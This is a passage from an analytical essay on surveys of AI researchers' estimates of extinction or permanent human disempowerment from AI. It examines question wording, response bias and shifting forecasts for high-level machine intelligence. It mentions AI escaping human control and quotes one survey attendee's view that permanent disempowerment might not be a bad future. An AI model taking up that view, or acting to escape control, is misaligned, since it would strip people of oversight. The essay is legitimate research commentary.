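- The organisers edited the descriptions of some tasks, such as those in forecasts of what AI would be able to do, to keep them accurate.
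- They added two direct questions about extinction.
- People who had taken part in 2016 or 2019 received a slightly longer questionnaire, with the questions they had answered before.

The respondents changed far more. At least three in five of the researchers invited in 2022 had not been invited in 2016, because the 2016 list was only 38% as long as the 2022 list. Many of the newcomers had probably entered the field when AI safety was already a familiar subject. The increases could come from researchers who changed their minds, from newcomers with different views, or from both.

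AI Impacts planned to separate these explanations by contacting everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and comparing their answers over time. But its summary of the 2022 results contains no figures from that comparison, so it can't show how much of the rise came from researchers changing their minds.

### The first direct questions about extinction

The organisers asked some respondents one of two new questions to find out what people meant when they gave a probability to "extremely bad" outcomes. The first was how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%.

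The second question replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which excluded catastrophes in which people keep control of AI and use it to destroy one another. The median answer was 10%, although the second question describes only one way the event in the first could happen.

For either version, respondents don't have to assume that HLMI will exist, as they do for the overall-impact question. They can therefore give a low number if they think it never will, and they can include risks from less capable systems. Both versions also count a future in which humans survive but permanently lose their power, and neither sets a time limit.

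The 5% from the first version matches the median on the overall-impact question. This is only weak evidence that researchers had something like extinction in mind when they answered the older question, because different people can produce the same median for different reasons.

Only 149 people answered the first version and 162 the second, and AI Impacts considers chance a possible explanation for the odd result. With 149 answers, the median for the whole population could plausibly lie anywhere between the 42nd and 58th percentiles of the sample. On the overall-impact question, answers rose from below 10% to 10% or more at the 52nd percentile, within that range. If the answers here were spread the same way, chance alone could produce a median of either 5% or 10%. Another possible explanation is that people can find a specific story, here one about losing control, more likely than a general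 statement that includes it.

Question order could also have influenced the answers. In the AI Impacts questionnaire, the questions about extinction come after Russell's argument and a definition of safety research that mentions "long-term existential risks". Each respondent received only a selection of the questions, so some may have seen this material shortly before giving a probability of extinction, while others may not have.

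### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Their survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey, ran in May and June 2022. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement, then predicted how many of their colleagues would. Comparing the answers with the predictions shows whether respondents overestimated or underestimated support for a view.

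Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed at least weakly that decisions by AI systems could plausibly lead, within this century, to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

The 36% is the share of respondents who agreed, not a probability, and agreeing required only finding the catastrophe plausible. A researcher who gave it a 2% chance could reasonably agree or disagree. Unlike the ESPAI questions, the statement has a time limit and covers disasters that most of humanity might survive. Some respondents complained that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% understates how many were seriously concerned about negative effects of AI. That may be right, but it does not mean that more than 36% thought a catastrophe on this scale was plausible. Other respondents objected to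 the idea that AI makes "decisions" at all, since people choose the data, design and uses of these systems.

Most respondents who agreed with the catastrophe statement still expected NLP research to have a positive effect on the world. Those who expected a positive effect made up 87% of the sample, and 32% of them found such a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of the rest.

The sample has obvious weaknesses. The survey targeted people who had published at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society in the field. Of the 6,323 people who qualified, 327 (about 5%) took part. The organisers advertised through a mailing list, at a conference and on social media, and 37% of respondents heard about the survey on Twitter. Researchers in the United States made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the society's members.

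On some subjects the respondents' predictions were badly wrong. On average they expected 47% to agree that larger versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. The researchers who believed in scaling were visible enough that their view seemed much more common than it was.

Michael and colleagues do not pick out the catastrophe statement as one whose popularity researchers overestimated or underestimated. On a related statement, that artificial general intelligence should be an important concern for NLP researchers, 58% agreed and the predictions were divided in much the same way. So the metasurvey offers no clear sign that researchers greatly overestimated or underestimated how many of their colleagues were worried.

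Respondents underestimated by more than 15 percentage points the share of their colleagues who thought NLP was good for the world, and Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may be overrepresented in public debate. But people can be pessimistic about NLP because of biased systems, misuse or energy consumption, so this is only weak evidence that people who fear a catastrophe are overrepresented.

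Comparing predictions with results is an imperfect test of whether researchers misjudged their colleagues. People who have no idea tend to guess near the middle, which makes any minority view seem overestimated. Respondents were also not very good at predicting. Even the most accurate group missed by 18.5 points on average, and those who were completely confident did worst. Respondents were also predicting the views of the whole target group, but the results came from the 5% who took part. A gap could therefore mean that researchers misjudged their colleagues, or that they judged them correctly and the sample was unusual.

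### What could be concluded before ChatGPT

By November 2022 there was good evidence that serious concern about an AI catastrophe extended beyond outsiders and a handful of eccentrics. The ESPAI sample would have to be extremely unrepresentative for the concern to be rare among published researchers. Even if nobody who ignored the invitation would have given the worst outcome a probability of 10% or more, the respondents who did would make up about 8% of everyone invited, or roughly 350 people. This assumes that respondents who skipped the question resembled those who answered it. The true share was presumably much higher.

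Whether the concerned camp had grown since 2016 depends on how it is defined. At least half of respondents in both ESPAI waves put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, so the surveys show no clear growth by that measure. The share who wanted safety research to have more priority rose from about half to more than two-thirds. The group giving the highest probabilities also appears to have grown. These results don't establish that individual researchers changed their minds, and the 2019 panel is too small to show whether they did.

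Most of the publicity for the 2022 surveys came in 2023. Of the ten notable citations of the 2022 ESPAI that AI Impacts lists, nine date from 2023, including several in *The New York Times*. Fortune (2023) reported the NLP survey's 36% in April 2023, after it had appeared in an annual Stanford University report, and presented it as a warning of "nuclear-level catastrophe". The researchers had given their answers about five months before ChatGPT was released, though readers who saw the figure that spring could easily have taken it for a reaction to ChatGPT.

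## The 2023 researcher survey and its wider pool

Katja Grace's team ran the third ESPAI wave in October 2023, fourteen months after the second. Between the two waves, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Two open letters, the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause on giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk, also drew many signatures and wide publicity. If warnings had become more prominent because more researchers were starting to agree with them, the third wave should have shown more concern than the second.

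The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues. It kept NeurIPS and ICML from before and added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. It found email addresses for 20,066 people, nearly five times as many as it had contacted in 2022. About 1,600 emails bounced. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%, compared with 17% in 2022.

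In 2023, the team also began offering people $50 to take part. It first wrote to two random groups of 1,003 people and made the offer to only one of them. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team then extended the offer to everyone. According to Grace and colleagues, 95% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 73% in 2022.

### The results on risk

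The table compares the two waves on the probability of an "extremely bad" overall impact and on the direct extinction question, which had a third version in 2023. Everyone received the overall-impact question and one randomly assigned version of the extinction question.

| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
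| Overall impact of HLMI is "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 14% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | not asked | not asked | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

None of the medians changed. But on the overall-impact question, the mean fell by five points, and the share of respondents who gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The change in that share has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

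The most worried respondents also gave lower estimates than their counterparts in 2022. The 2022 respondents who answered 10% or more must have averaged between 23% and 29%. The published 2023 figures (58% of respondents at 5% or more, 38% at 10% or more, a mean of 9%) imply that the equivalent group averaged between 13% and 21%. By this measure, the group was smaller and less pessimistic than in 2022, even though public debate about extinction had become much more intense.

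The other outcomes suggest where the probability went:

| Overall impact of HLMI | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 20% | 25% | 29% |
| Neutral | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 9% |

All three moderate outcomes gained, and Grace and colleagues report that the average probability of extreme outcomes, good or bad, fell slightly.

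On the direct extinction question, by contrast, the mean answer rose by half a point for the broadest version and fell by about one point for the loss-of-control version. The 2022 samples were so small that the margins of error on these changes are roughly 3.8 and 4.5 points. Combining the two versions, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a change of −0.2 points with a margin of about 2.9. These results are consistent with a modest rise or fall, but not with a fall of five points.

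One possible reason for the fall is that many people abandoned the 2022 survey. Only 559 of its 738 respondents answered the overall-impact question, and if the other 179 were less worried, the 2022 mean was too high. But this cannot explain the whole fall, because even if all 179 had answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, still above the 9% of 2023.

Question order may also have affected the answers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the order and flow of the questions among its changes from 2022. According to AI Impacts, half of respondents in 2023 considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction. Someone who has just thought about those harms may put more probability on "on balance bad" and less on "extremely bad". Because the half that saw the everyday risks first was chosen at random, comparing the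 two halves of the sample would show whether this happened.

Answers to the other safety questions gave mixed evidence on whether concern rose or fell. About the same share as in 2022, 70%, wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. On Stuart Russell's argument about badly specified objectives, 86% saw a problem of at least moderate importance, up from 82%, and the share who thought it less valuable to work on than other problems fell from 40% to 30%. But the share who placed it among the most important problems in the field also fell, from 21% to 13%.

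### A narrower event with a higher probability

The versions of the direct question also test the effect of wording. As in 2022, the median answer was 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the broadest version, even though the loss-of-control version describes a narrower event.

Chance could reasonably explain this in 2022, when the samples were small, but it was a much less plausible explanation in 2023, when the means differed by 3.2 points with a margin of error of about 2.3. Because respondents were assigned at random, the wording probably caused the difference. Its effect is probably larger than 3.2 points, because consistent respondents would have given the narrower event a lower probability.

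The medians make the gap look bigger than it was. On the broadest version, 47% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, compared with 51% on the loss-of-control version. This four-point difference is within the margin of error, but it doubled the median because the two shares fall on either side of 50%.

A shift that small could also double the median between waves, and a newspaper could then report that researchers now considered extinction twice as likely. A reader who sees such a jump, as on a direct question in the 2024 wave, needs the mean and the threshold shares to judge how much opinion has moved. A change of two or three points in the mean is hard to interpret even in a large sample, because a difference of a few words in the question moved it that far within a single wave. A new question order or a recent news story might do the same.

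Estimates were lower when the question set a 100-year limit, as logic requires. The mean was 14.4% with the limit and 16.2% without it, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 41% with the limit and 47% without it. The difference in means is just within the margin of error. Taken at face value, it suggests that respondents placed nearly nine-tenths of the risk within the next century.

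A question's format may affect answers as much as its wording. In 2023 the mean probability for an "extremely bad" impact was 9%, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment was 16.2%, although the first category sounds at least as broad. Part of the gap could be risk from systems less capable than HLMI, which only the direct question covers. But respondents also had to divide 100% among five outcomes in the overall-impact question, unlike in the direct one, and those who wanted to put something on each had less left for the worst.

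AI Impacts argues that the headline finding is robust because every version of the question produced a median of at least 5%. This reasonably supports the claim that a typical researcher takes the possibility seriously, but it does not help much with measuring a trend. If the median can be 5% or 10% depending on the phrasing, the survey could miss a substantial change in opinion or suggest one that never happened.

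### Whether the added venues could hide a change

Of everyone who opened the 2023 survey, only 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML. If researchers from the four added venues were less worried than those from NeurIPS and ICML, including them would have lowered the measured level of concern and could have hidden a rise.

Grace and colleagues say that authors from the old and new venues held similar opinions. The comparison they publish to support this covers only forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance of HLMI differed by about three months. Their dates for full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, differed by about six years. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues say more cautiously that opinions were very similar "where we checked".

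Neither the paper nor its appendices break down the answers about extinction, or about the overall impact of HLMI, by venue. AI Impacts notes that the expanded survey produced similar answers on existential risk, but this compares the 2023 total with the 2022 total. The totals could also be similar if concern had risen among NeurIPS and ICML authors but was lower among researchers from the added venues. The team has put anonymised answers online, but nobody appears to have used them to publish a breakdown of the risk answers by venue.

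Without one, Kitagawa's decomposition can still show how different the newcomers would have to be. Start with the share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least 10%, which fell from 48% to 38%. Suppose NeurIPS and ICML authors had not changed at all. The 2023 total would then be

0.58 × 48 + 0.42 × r = 38

where *r* is the share among authors from the added venues. Solving for *r* gives about 24%. If the newcomers would also have been at 24% in 2022, the part of the change due to the mix of respondents is −0.42 × 48 + 0.42 × 24, or about −10 points, and the part due to changed answers is zero. The newcomers would have to be half as likely as the others to give a probability of 10% or more.

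The added venues might account for some of the fall in the mean from 14% to 9%, but probably not for most of it. If the mean among NeurIPS and ICML authors had stayed at 14%, researchers from the added venues would have to average about 2% to produce that fall. That is possible, but it would be strange for two groups that agree so closely about when HLMI will arrive to differ sevenfold on how likely it is to end in catastrophe.

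For the direct question, what matters is whether the new mix could have hidden a rise. The mean for the broadest version went from 15.7% to 16.2%:

| Assumed change among NeurIPS and ICML authors | Their mean in 2023 | Mean needed among the newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.7% | 16.9% |
| Up 2 points | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| Up 5 points | 20.7% | 10.0% |
| Up 10 points | 25.7% | 3.1% |

A two-point rise among NeurIPS and ICML authors could easily have gone unnoticed, because the newcomers would only have had to be somewhat less worried than the rest to hide it. A five-point rise would have stayed hidden if the newcomers were half as worried as the rest, and a ten-point rise if they were hardly worried at all. The flat result is therefore good evidence against a large increase in that group, but weak evidence against a small one.

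The mix of respondents could also have changed in where they studied. On the direct question, the median answer was 10% among respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America. If the added venues brought in more researchers from Asia, the wider pool could have raised the overall figure and hidden a fall.

Time in the field made a smaller difference. Of all respondents, 58% gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 54% of those with five or more years in their current field, 51% of those with ten or more, and 48% of those with twenty or more. These differences are too small for turnover to have had much effect in fourteen months, but over a decade it could add a few points to the share.

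### Earlier dates for HLMI

Forecasts of when HLMI will arrive changed far more than estimates of the danger. These are the years by which respondents, taken together, gave HLMI a 50% chance:

| Wave | Year | Years after the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The date barely changed between the first two waves, then moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT. (AI Impacts first reported the 2022 figure as 2059, and small changes to its code and data cleaning shifted it to 2060.) Grace and colleagues tested the change among people who had estimated the number of years until there is a 50% chance of HLMI. After they discarded the most extreme answers, the average was about 12.5 years shorter, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4.

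These forecasts can be split by venue, and the split rules out any important effect from the change in the mix of respondents. The groups differed by a quarter of a year and newcomers made up 42% of the pool, so the change in mix could account for roughly a tenth of a year of the thirteen-year fall. By the same rough calculation, it would account for less than three years of the 48-year fall in the forecast for full automation of labour (from 2164 to 2116).

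The dates depend on method as much as the risk figures do. In 2023, respondents asked when HLMI would reach a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked how likely it was within a given period put it 34 years away. The published date combines the two. Even the 34-year forecast was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so the difference in format cannot explain the shift to earlier dates.

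Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data. He pooled the answers about HLMI with those about full automation of labour, reasoning that both describe machines that can do all human work, and took the median forecast at each point where Grace's team had taken the mean. This moved the date for a 50% chance from 2047 to 2073, a shift of 26 years and twice the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. The series above is still informative because Grace's team analysed the waves in much the same way.

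Forecasts can vary erratically even when the survey method stays the same. The forecast date for full automation of labour rose from 2138 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, then fell to 2116 in 2023. The rise may have been mostly noise, since it is based on 97 responses in 2016 and 202 in 2022. The fall in 2023 was statistically significant, and the HLMI date also fell.

### What a flat median for risk means

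ESPAI's forecasts of HLMI changed greatly in little more than a year, which shows that the survey can detect a large change of opinion. This makes it harder to attribute the unchanged risk median to an insensitive survey. If most researchers had come to see catastrophe as likely rather than remote, the answers to the risk questions should have shown it.

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) can change much more easily than the median probability of the worst outcome. Respondents can enter any number of years, and the published date combines all their forecasts, so every shift affects it. The risk median depends only on answers near the middle. It stayed at 5% when the share of respondents answering 10% or more fell ten points to 38%, and it could have stayed there even if that share had then risen by almost twelve points.

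A researcher can also consistently expect HLMI sooner without expecting it to be more dangerous. The overall-impact question is about what happens after HLMI arrives, whenever that is, so a researcher who moves her forecast from 2060 to 2047 need not change her answer. The broadest version of the direct question has no deadline either, so an earlier forecast affects her answer only if she also thinks HLMI is more likely to arrive at all.

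An earlier date should raise the probability if less time to prepare makes catastrophe more likely. Many people who worry about extinction believe this, but researchers in general were divided on whether speed is bad. When Grace's team asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. The 38% might even have been reassured to hear that HLMI could arrive sooner.

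Answers to the version with the 100-year limit are the most likely to change when forecasts for HLMI move earlier, because an earlier arrival leaves more of the 100 years for something to go wrong. The team first asked this version in 2023, so it can't show whether the thirteen-year shift changed answers, but it gives later surveys a baseline. Even for this version the effect may be small, because 2060 was already well within the 100 years, and moving the forecast to 2047 adds little to the chance that HLMI arrives in that time.

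## The dispute over who answers and what a stated probability means

When Katja Grace's team released the 2023 results in January 2024, headlines said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected researchers' objections to the survey. One suspected that junior people and people eager to be heard were more likely to respond. Others thought the questions encouraged alarm, or doubted that respondents had done the analysis needed to estimate a probability of extinction. Grace answered some of this criticism in the article and much more of it in AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ on the survey's methods. The FAQ also addresses the suspicion that people worried about AI are more likely to respond.

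### What 15% of researchers can reveal about the other 85%

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, received an invitation in 2023 and didn't respond. She told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She suspected that people who do respond are more junior and get less email, or are "keen to have their voices heard".

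Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. We can call these respondents concerned and use 40% as a round figure for their share. Of every 100 researchers contacted, 15 answered and 6 of those were concerned. The true share among all 100 could therefore be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 85 who didn't answer are concerned, to 91%, if all of them are. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

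Neither extreme is plausible, so it helps to ask how much more likely concerned people would have to be to respond. Call the true share of concerned researchers *p*, their response rate *a*, and everyone else's response rate *b*. Out of *N* people invited, *N* × *p* × *a* concerned people and *N* × (1 − *p*) × *b* others will answer. Dividing the first number by the second gives a general rule:

Observed odds = true odds × (*a* / *b*)

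The odds are the share who are concerned divided by the share who are not. In the example, the observed odds are 40/60, or 0.67. If concerned researchers are twice as likely to answer, the true odds are half that, 0.33, so 25% of researchers are concerned. The response rates would then be 24% among the concerned and 12% among the rest.

| Response rate of concerned researchers, compared with others | True share, if 40% of respondents are concerned |
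|---|---|
| Half as high | 57% |
| The same | 40% |
| 1.5 times as high | 31% |
| Twice as high | 25% |
| 3 times as high | 18% |
| 5 times as high | 12% |

Concern would be rare among researchers only if concerned researchers were far more likely to respond, but a smaller bias could put the true median below the reported 5%. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome on the overall-impact question a probability of 5% or more. If such people were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else (for example, 17.4% against 12.6%), only half of all researchers would be at 5% or more, and any stronger bias would push the true median below 5%. A median of 2% or 3% would still mean that the typical researcher takes the possibility seriously.

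### Grace's replies on who took part

Grace considers a 15% response rate normal or high for a survey of this kind. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues, who recruited AI researchers by similar methods, got 4%. These comparisons suggest that her team was persistent, but they don't show that the answers are unbiased, because the rule above depends only on the ratio of the two groups' response rates. If 96% of concerned researchers and 48% of the others had answered, the overall response rate would be 60%, but the survey would still put the share of concerned researchers at 40% when it was actually 25%.

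A better argument is that people can't choose to take a survey because of a subject they don't know it covers. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Some recipients could still have guessed, since the invitation listed the organisers' affiliations and linked to earlier waves. AI Impacts replies that the linked pages don't give extinction much prominence. That may be right, but newspapers had been citing the 2022 results in 2023, and researchers who remembered the coverage could have guessed the subject without following a link.

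Grace also tried different affiliations and logos in 2022, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its warnings about AI. Each combination drew responses from 8% to 9% of recipients before reminders. She admits this was not a careful experiment. A logo could also change which people respond without changing how many do. The 2016 wave is more persuasive because hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts then, yet the response rate was higher than in 2023 and the median for the worst outcome was also 5%.

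Others may have stayed away after seeing the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AI society AAAI, read them and declined. AI Impacts reports that about 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering any, and that they can see only the first three pages, of which only the third mentions extinction. If the people who opened the survey were a fair sample of researchers, the extreme case is that everyone who left would have given the worst outcome less than 5%. The share giving at least 10% would then fall from 38% to 32% (0.85 × 38), and the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, so the median would drop just below 5%.

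About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Grace considers what would happen if the missing 5% were the least concerned, and another 5% had skipped the direct extinction question for the same reason. The true medians would then lie at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, and the answer at both is still 5%. Sceptics quitting partway through therefore does not explain the result.

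She also concludes from the same figure that few people can have refused to start because of the subject, since anyone who disliked it that much would also have quit on reaching it. This is less convincing, because someone who has already answered several pages and expects $50 has good reasons to finish a survey they would never have begun. The payment probably helps more, because it gives people with no interest in extinction a reason to take part.

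Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to respond. A handful of people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. To estimate the largest number of safety researchers there could be, she uses a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, that the subject was a particular interest of theirs. If all of them gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance and were removed, the share of the remaining respondents who gave it at least 10% would be (38 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3), or 31%. By the same calculation, 53% of the remaining respondents would still give it 5% or more. Safety researchers therefore cannot have produced the median on their own, even on the absurd assumption that none of them belongs in a survey of AI researchers.

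The strongest reply is that the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Such people are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey because they are worried about AI, so it is hard to attribute the median to activists. The result is weaker evidence about the size of the concerned camp, which the median tracks poorly. Excluding the most engaged respondents also doesn't correct for any sceptics who never replied.

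Some researchers refuse to take part on principle. In the 2024 wave, AI Impacts included a link where people could explain why they declined. Out of tens of thousands, 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent harm they expected such research to cause, for example by building support for slowing AI down. Grace says 10% of non-respondents could conceivably have motives of this kind, though she doubts the figure is that high. That would be 8.5% of everyone contacted. If all of them were unconcerned and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share stating a probability of at least 10% would fall from 38% to 35%, so Grace is right that the effect would be small.

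The team compared demographic groups and found biases in both directions. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they make up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as average to respond and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their lower response rate makes the sample understate researchers' concern.

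Mitchell's suspicion about junior researchers also has some support. Respondents to the 2016 wave were newer to the field than non-respondents. In 2023, only 48% of respondents with at least twenty years in their field gave the worst outcome a probability of 5% or more, so the median for that group was below 5%. Mitchell also complained that the survey leaves out the main conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT and AIES. Whether people who publish there should count as AI researchers is a question of definition, and the survey can measure a trend either way if its list of venues stays the same.

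None of these checks points to a bias large enough to make a rare view look common. But they could all easily miss a ratio of 1.4, which is enough to bring down the median.

### When a bias distorts the trend

Suppose concerned researchers are twice as likely as others to respond in every wave, and the true share who are concerned rises from 25% to 30%. The survey would show a rise from 40% to 46%. Both levels are at least 15 points too high, but the observed rise of about six points is close to the true rise of five. The true odds and the observed odds both rise by a factor of 1.29, because the ratio of response rates cancels when an analyst divides one wave's odds by the other's.

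A response bias that changes between waves is a much bigger problem than one that stays constant. If the true share of concerned people stayed at 25% but they went from being 2 times to 2.5 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the survey would show concern rising from 40% to 45% even though nobody had changed their mind.

A change in who responded could explain why the share of respondents giving the worst outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. If researchers with this view were 1.5 times as likely as others to respond in 2022, and equally likely in 2023, their true share was 38% in both years. The $50 payment the team introduced in 2023 could plausibly have caused such a change, since it would have appealed most to people with no special interest in the topic. A larger change could even have hidden an increase. If the ratio had fallen from 2 to 1, the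 true share would have risen from 32% to 38% while the survey showed a ten-point drop.

There is no direct evidence that the ratio changed this much. But efforts to reduce non-response bias can make each new wave less comparable with the last, even as they make it more accurate. Grace lists the remaining bias as a limitation of the survey and suggests measuring its effect by paying some people much more than $50 to respond. If higher pay brought in respondents who were less worried, that would also help to interpret the fall between 2022 and 2023.

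### The same question put to self-selected groups

Two small surveys from early 2026 suggest how much the choice of respondents can matter. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience at a March talk at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker was Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who co-wrote both the book and the paper. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after the event.

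The first question repeated the broadest version of ESPAI's direct extinction question and added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer before anyone spoke was in the 40% to 60% range.

The other group attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in work on existential risk and AI safety. In February the organisers asked them for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25%, and nobody gave less than 5%.

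| Respondents | Date | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, no time limit | October 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, within 100 years | October 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Summit attendees, before 2100 | February 2026 | 59 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | March 2026 | 89 | 40–60% | 50.5% |

Self-selection is the obvious explanation for these gaps, but there are others. More than two years of AI progress separate the researchers' answers from the rest. The summit question covered every cause of extinction, while the others covered only AI. At Harvard, respondents chose from seven ranges instead of typing a number. Anyone who thought 5% was about right had to tick a range labelled "unlikely", and the middle range, "roughly a coin flip", may have attracted people who had no idea. Kestin and Soares mention most of these problems. The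 table also shows, oddly, that people who came to hear a talk gave higher probabilities than people who work on the problem for a living. The ranges and the added instruction might help explain this.

Another comparison suggests that the Harvard audience was unusual even for Harvard. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because most of the audience were not students and the talk came two years after the survey.

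The talk probably affected the result far less than who attended did. After about an hour of presentation, discussion and questions, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and social pressure may explain some of the increase.

The Harvard survey also weakens Grace's point about respondents who had thought little about the subject. Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between how much attendees had previously heard about existential risk and the probabilities they gave before the talk. The attendees had all chosen to come to an event with an alarming title, and the newcomers seem to have been about as worried as the rest. A heavily self-selected sample can therefore give similar answers whether or not its members have thought much about the subject. This evidence is weak because only 16 attendees had heard little or nothing before. The comparison is also limited because the Harvard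 audience knew what the event was about, while most people who opened the ESPAI invitation probably did not know that it would lead to questions about extinction.

A few very worried people could have changed the researchers' mean only slightly. If the 10.3% of ESPAI respondents with a particular interest in the subject had averaged 34%, as the summit attendees did, the other respondents would have averaged (16.2 − 0.103 × 34) / 0.897, or 14.2%. Removing the entire group would therefore lower the mean by two points, from 16.2% to 14.2%.

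### Whether the questions invite alarm

Dietterich also objected to the questions themselves. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required people to assume that machines that outperform humans at everything will eventually exist. He said almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI would be able to do, or when. He believes such vague ideas distract from more urgent, existing problems.

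Dietterich is right about the overall-impact question, which assumes HLMI exists. But the direct extinction questions don't require that assumption, and their medians were as high or higher. Van Erven's complaint applies to the broadest direct question, but not to the versions that specify loss of control or a 100-year limit. If vagueness had produced the high answers, those two versions should have had lower medians, but their medians were 10% and 5%, respectively.

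The variety of wordings that Grace emphasises in her reply is a good test of whether one phrase produced the result. It can't test the complaint that asking the question at all puts the idea of extinction into people's heads, because every version mentions extinction and asks for a number. A survey could avoid this by asking an open question about the consequences of AI and counting how many people mention extinction unprompted. That count would measure salience and would probably be much lower. Grace herself says AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about other issues.

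She also concedes that nobody knows how much of the stated probability is for literal extinction and how much is for disempowerment or other disasters, which some respondents mentioned in their written comments. One attendee at the 2026 summit put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not be a bad future.

Some researchers also suggested that AI Impacts' funding had influenced the survey questions. AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and it has made AI risk one of its main causes. In the FAQ, AI Impacts replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please anyone, and that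 much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents. Grace thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to the funders to introduce bias.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the team bent the results for its funders. It doesn't address the milder possibility that people who take extinction seriously, and find funders who agree, will write different questions from people who don't. The best protection against that is to publish the questions and anonymised data, as the team has done.

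### Numbers for an event without precedent

Dietterich doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and nobody asked them to justify their figures. He would rather fund research that properly assesses each risk and benefit. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, arguing that numerical estimates lack the justification that policymaking requires. Forecasters normally start from how often similar events have happened, but it argues that extinction caused by AI is so unlike anything in the past that no suitable record exists.

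Grace largely agrees that the numbers are unreliable, but she argues that policymakers can't avoid guessing about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She adds that even bad forecasts can refute the claim that nobody in the field is worried.

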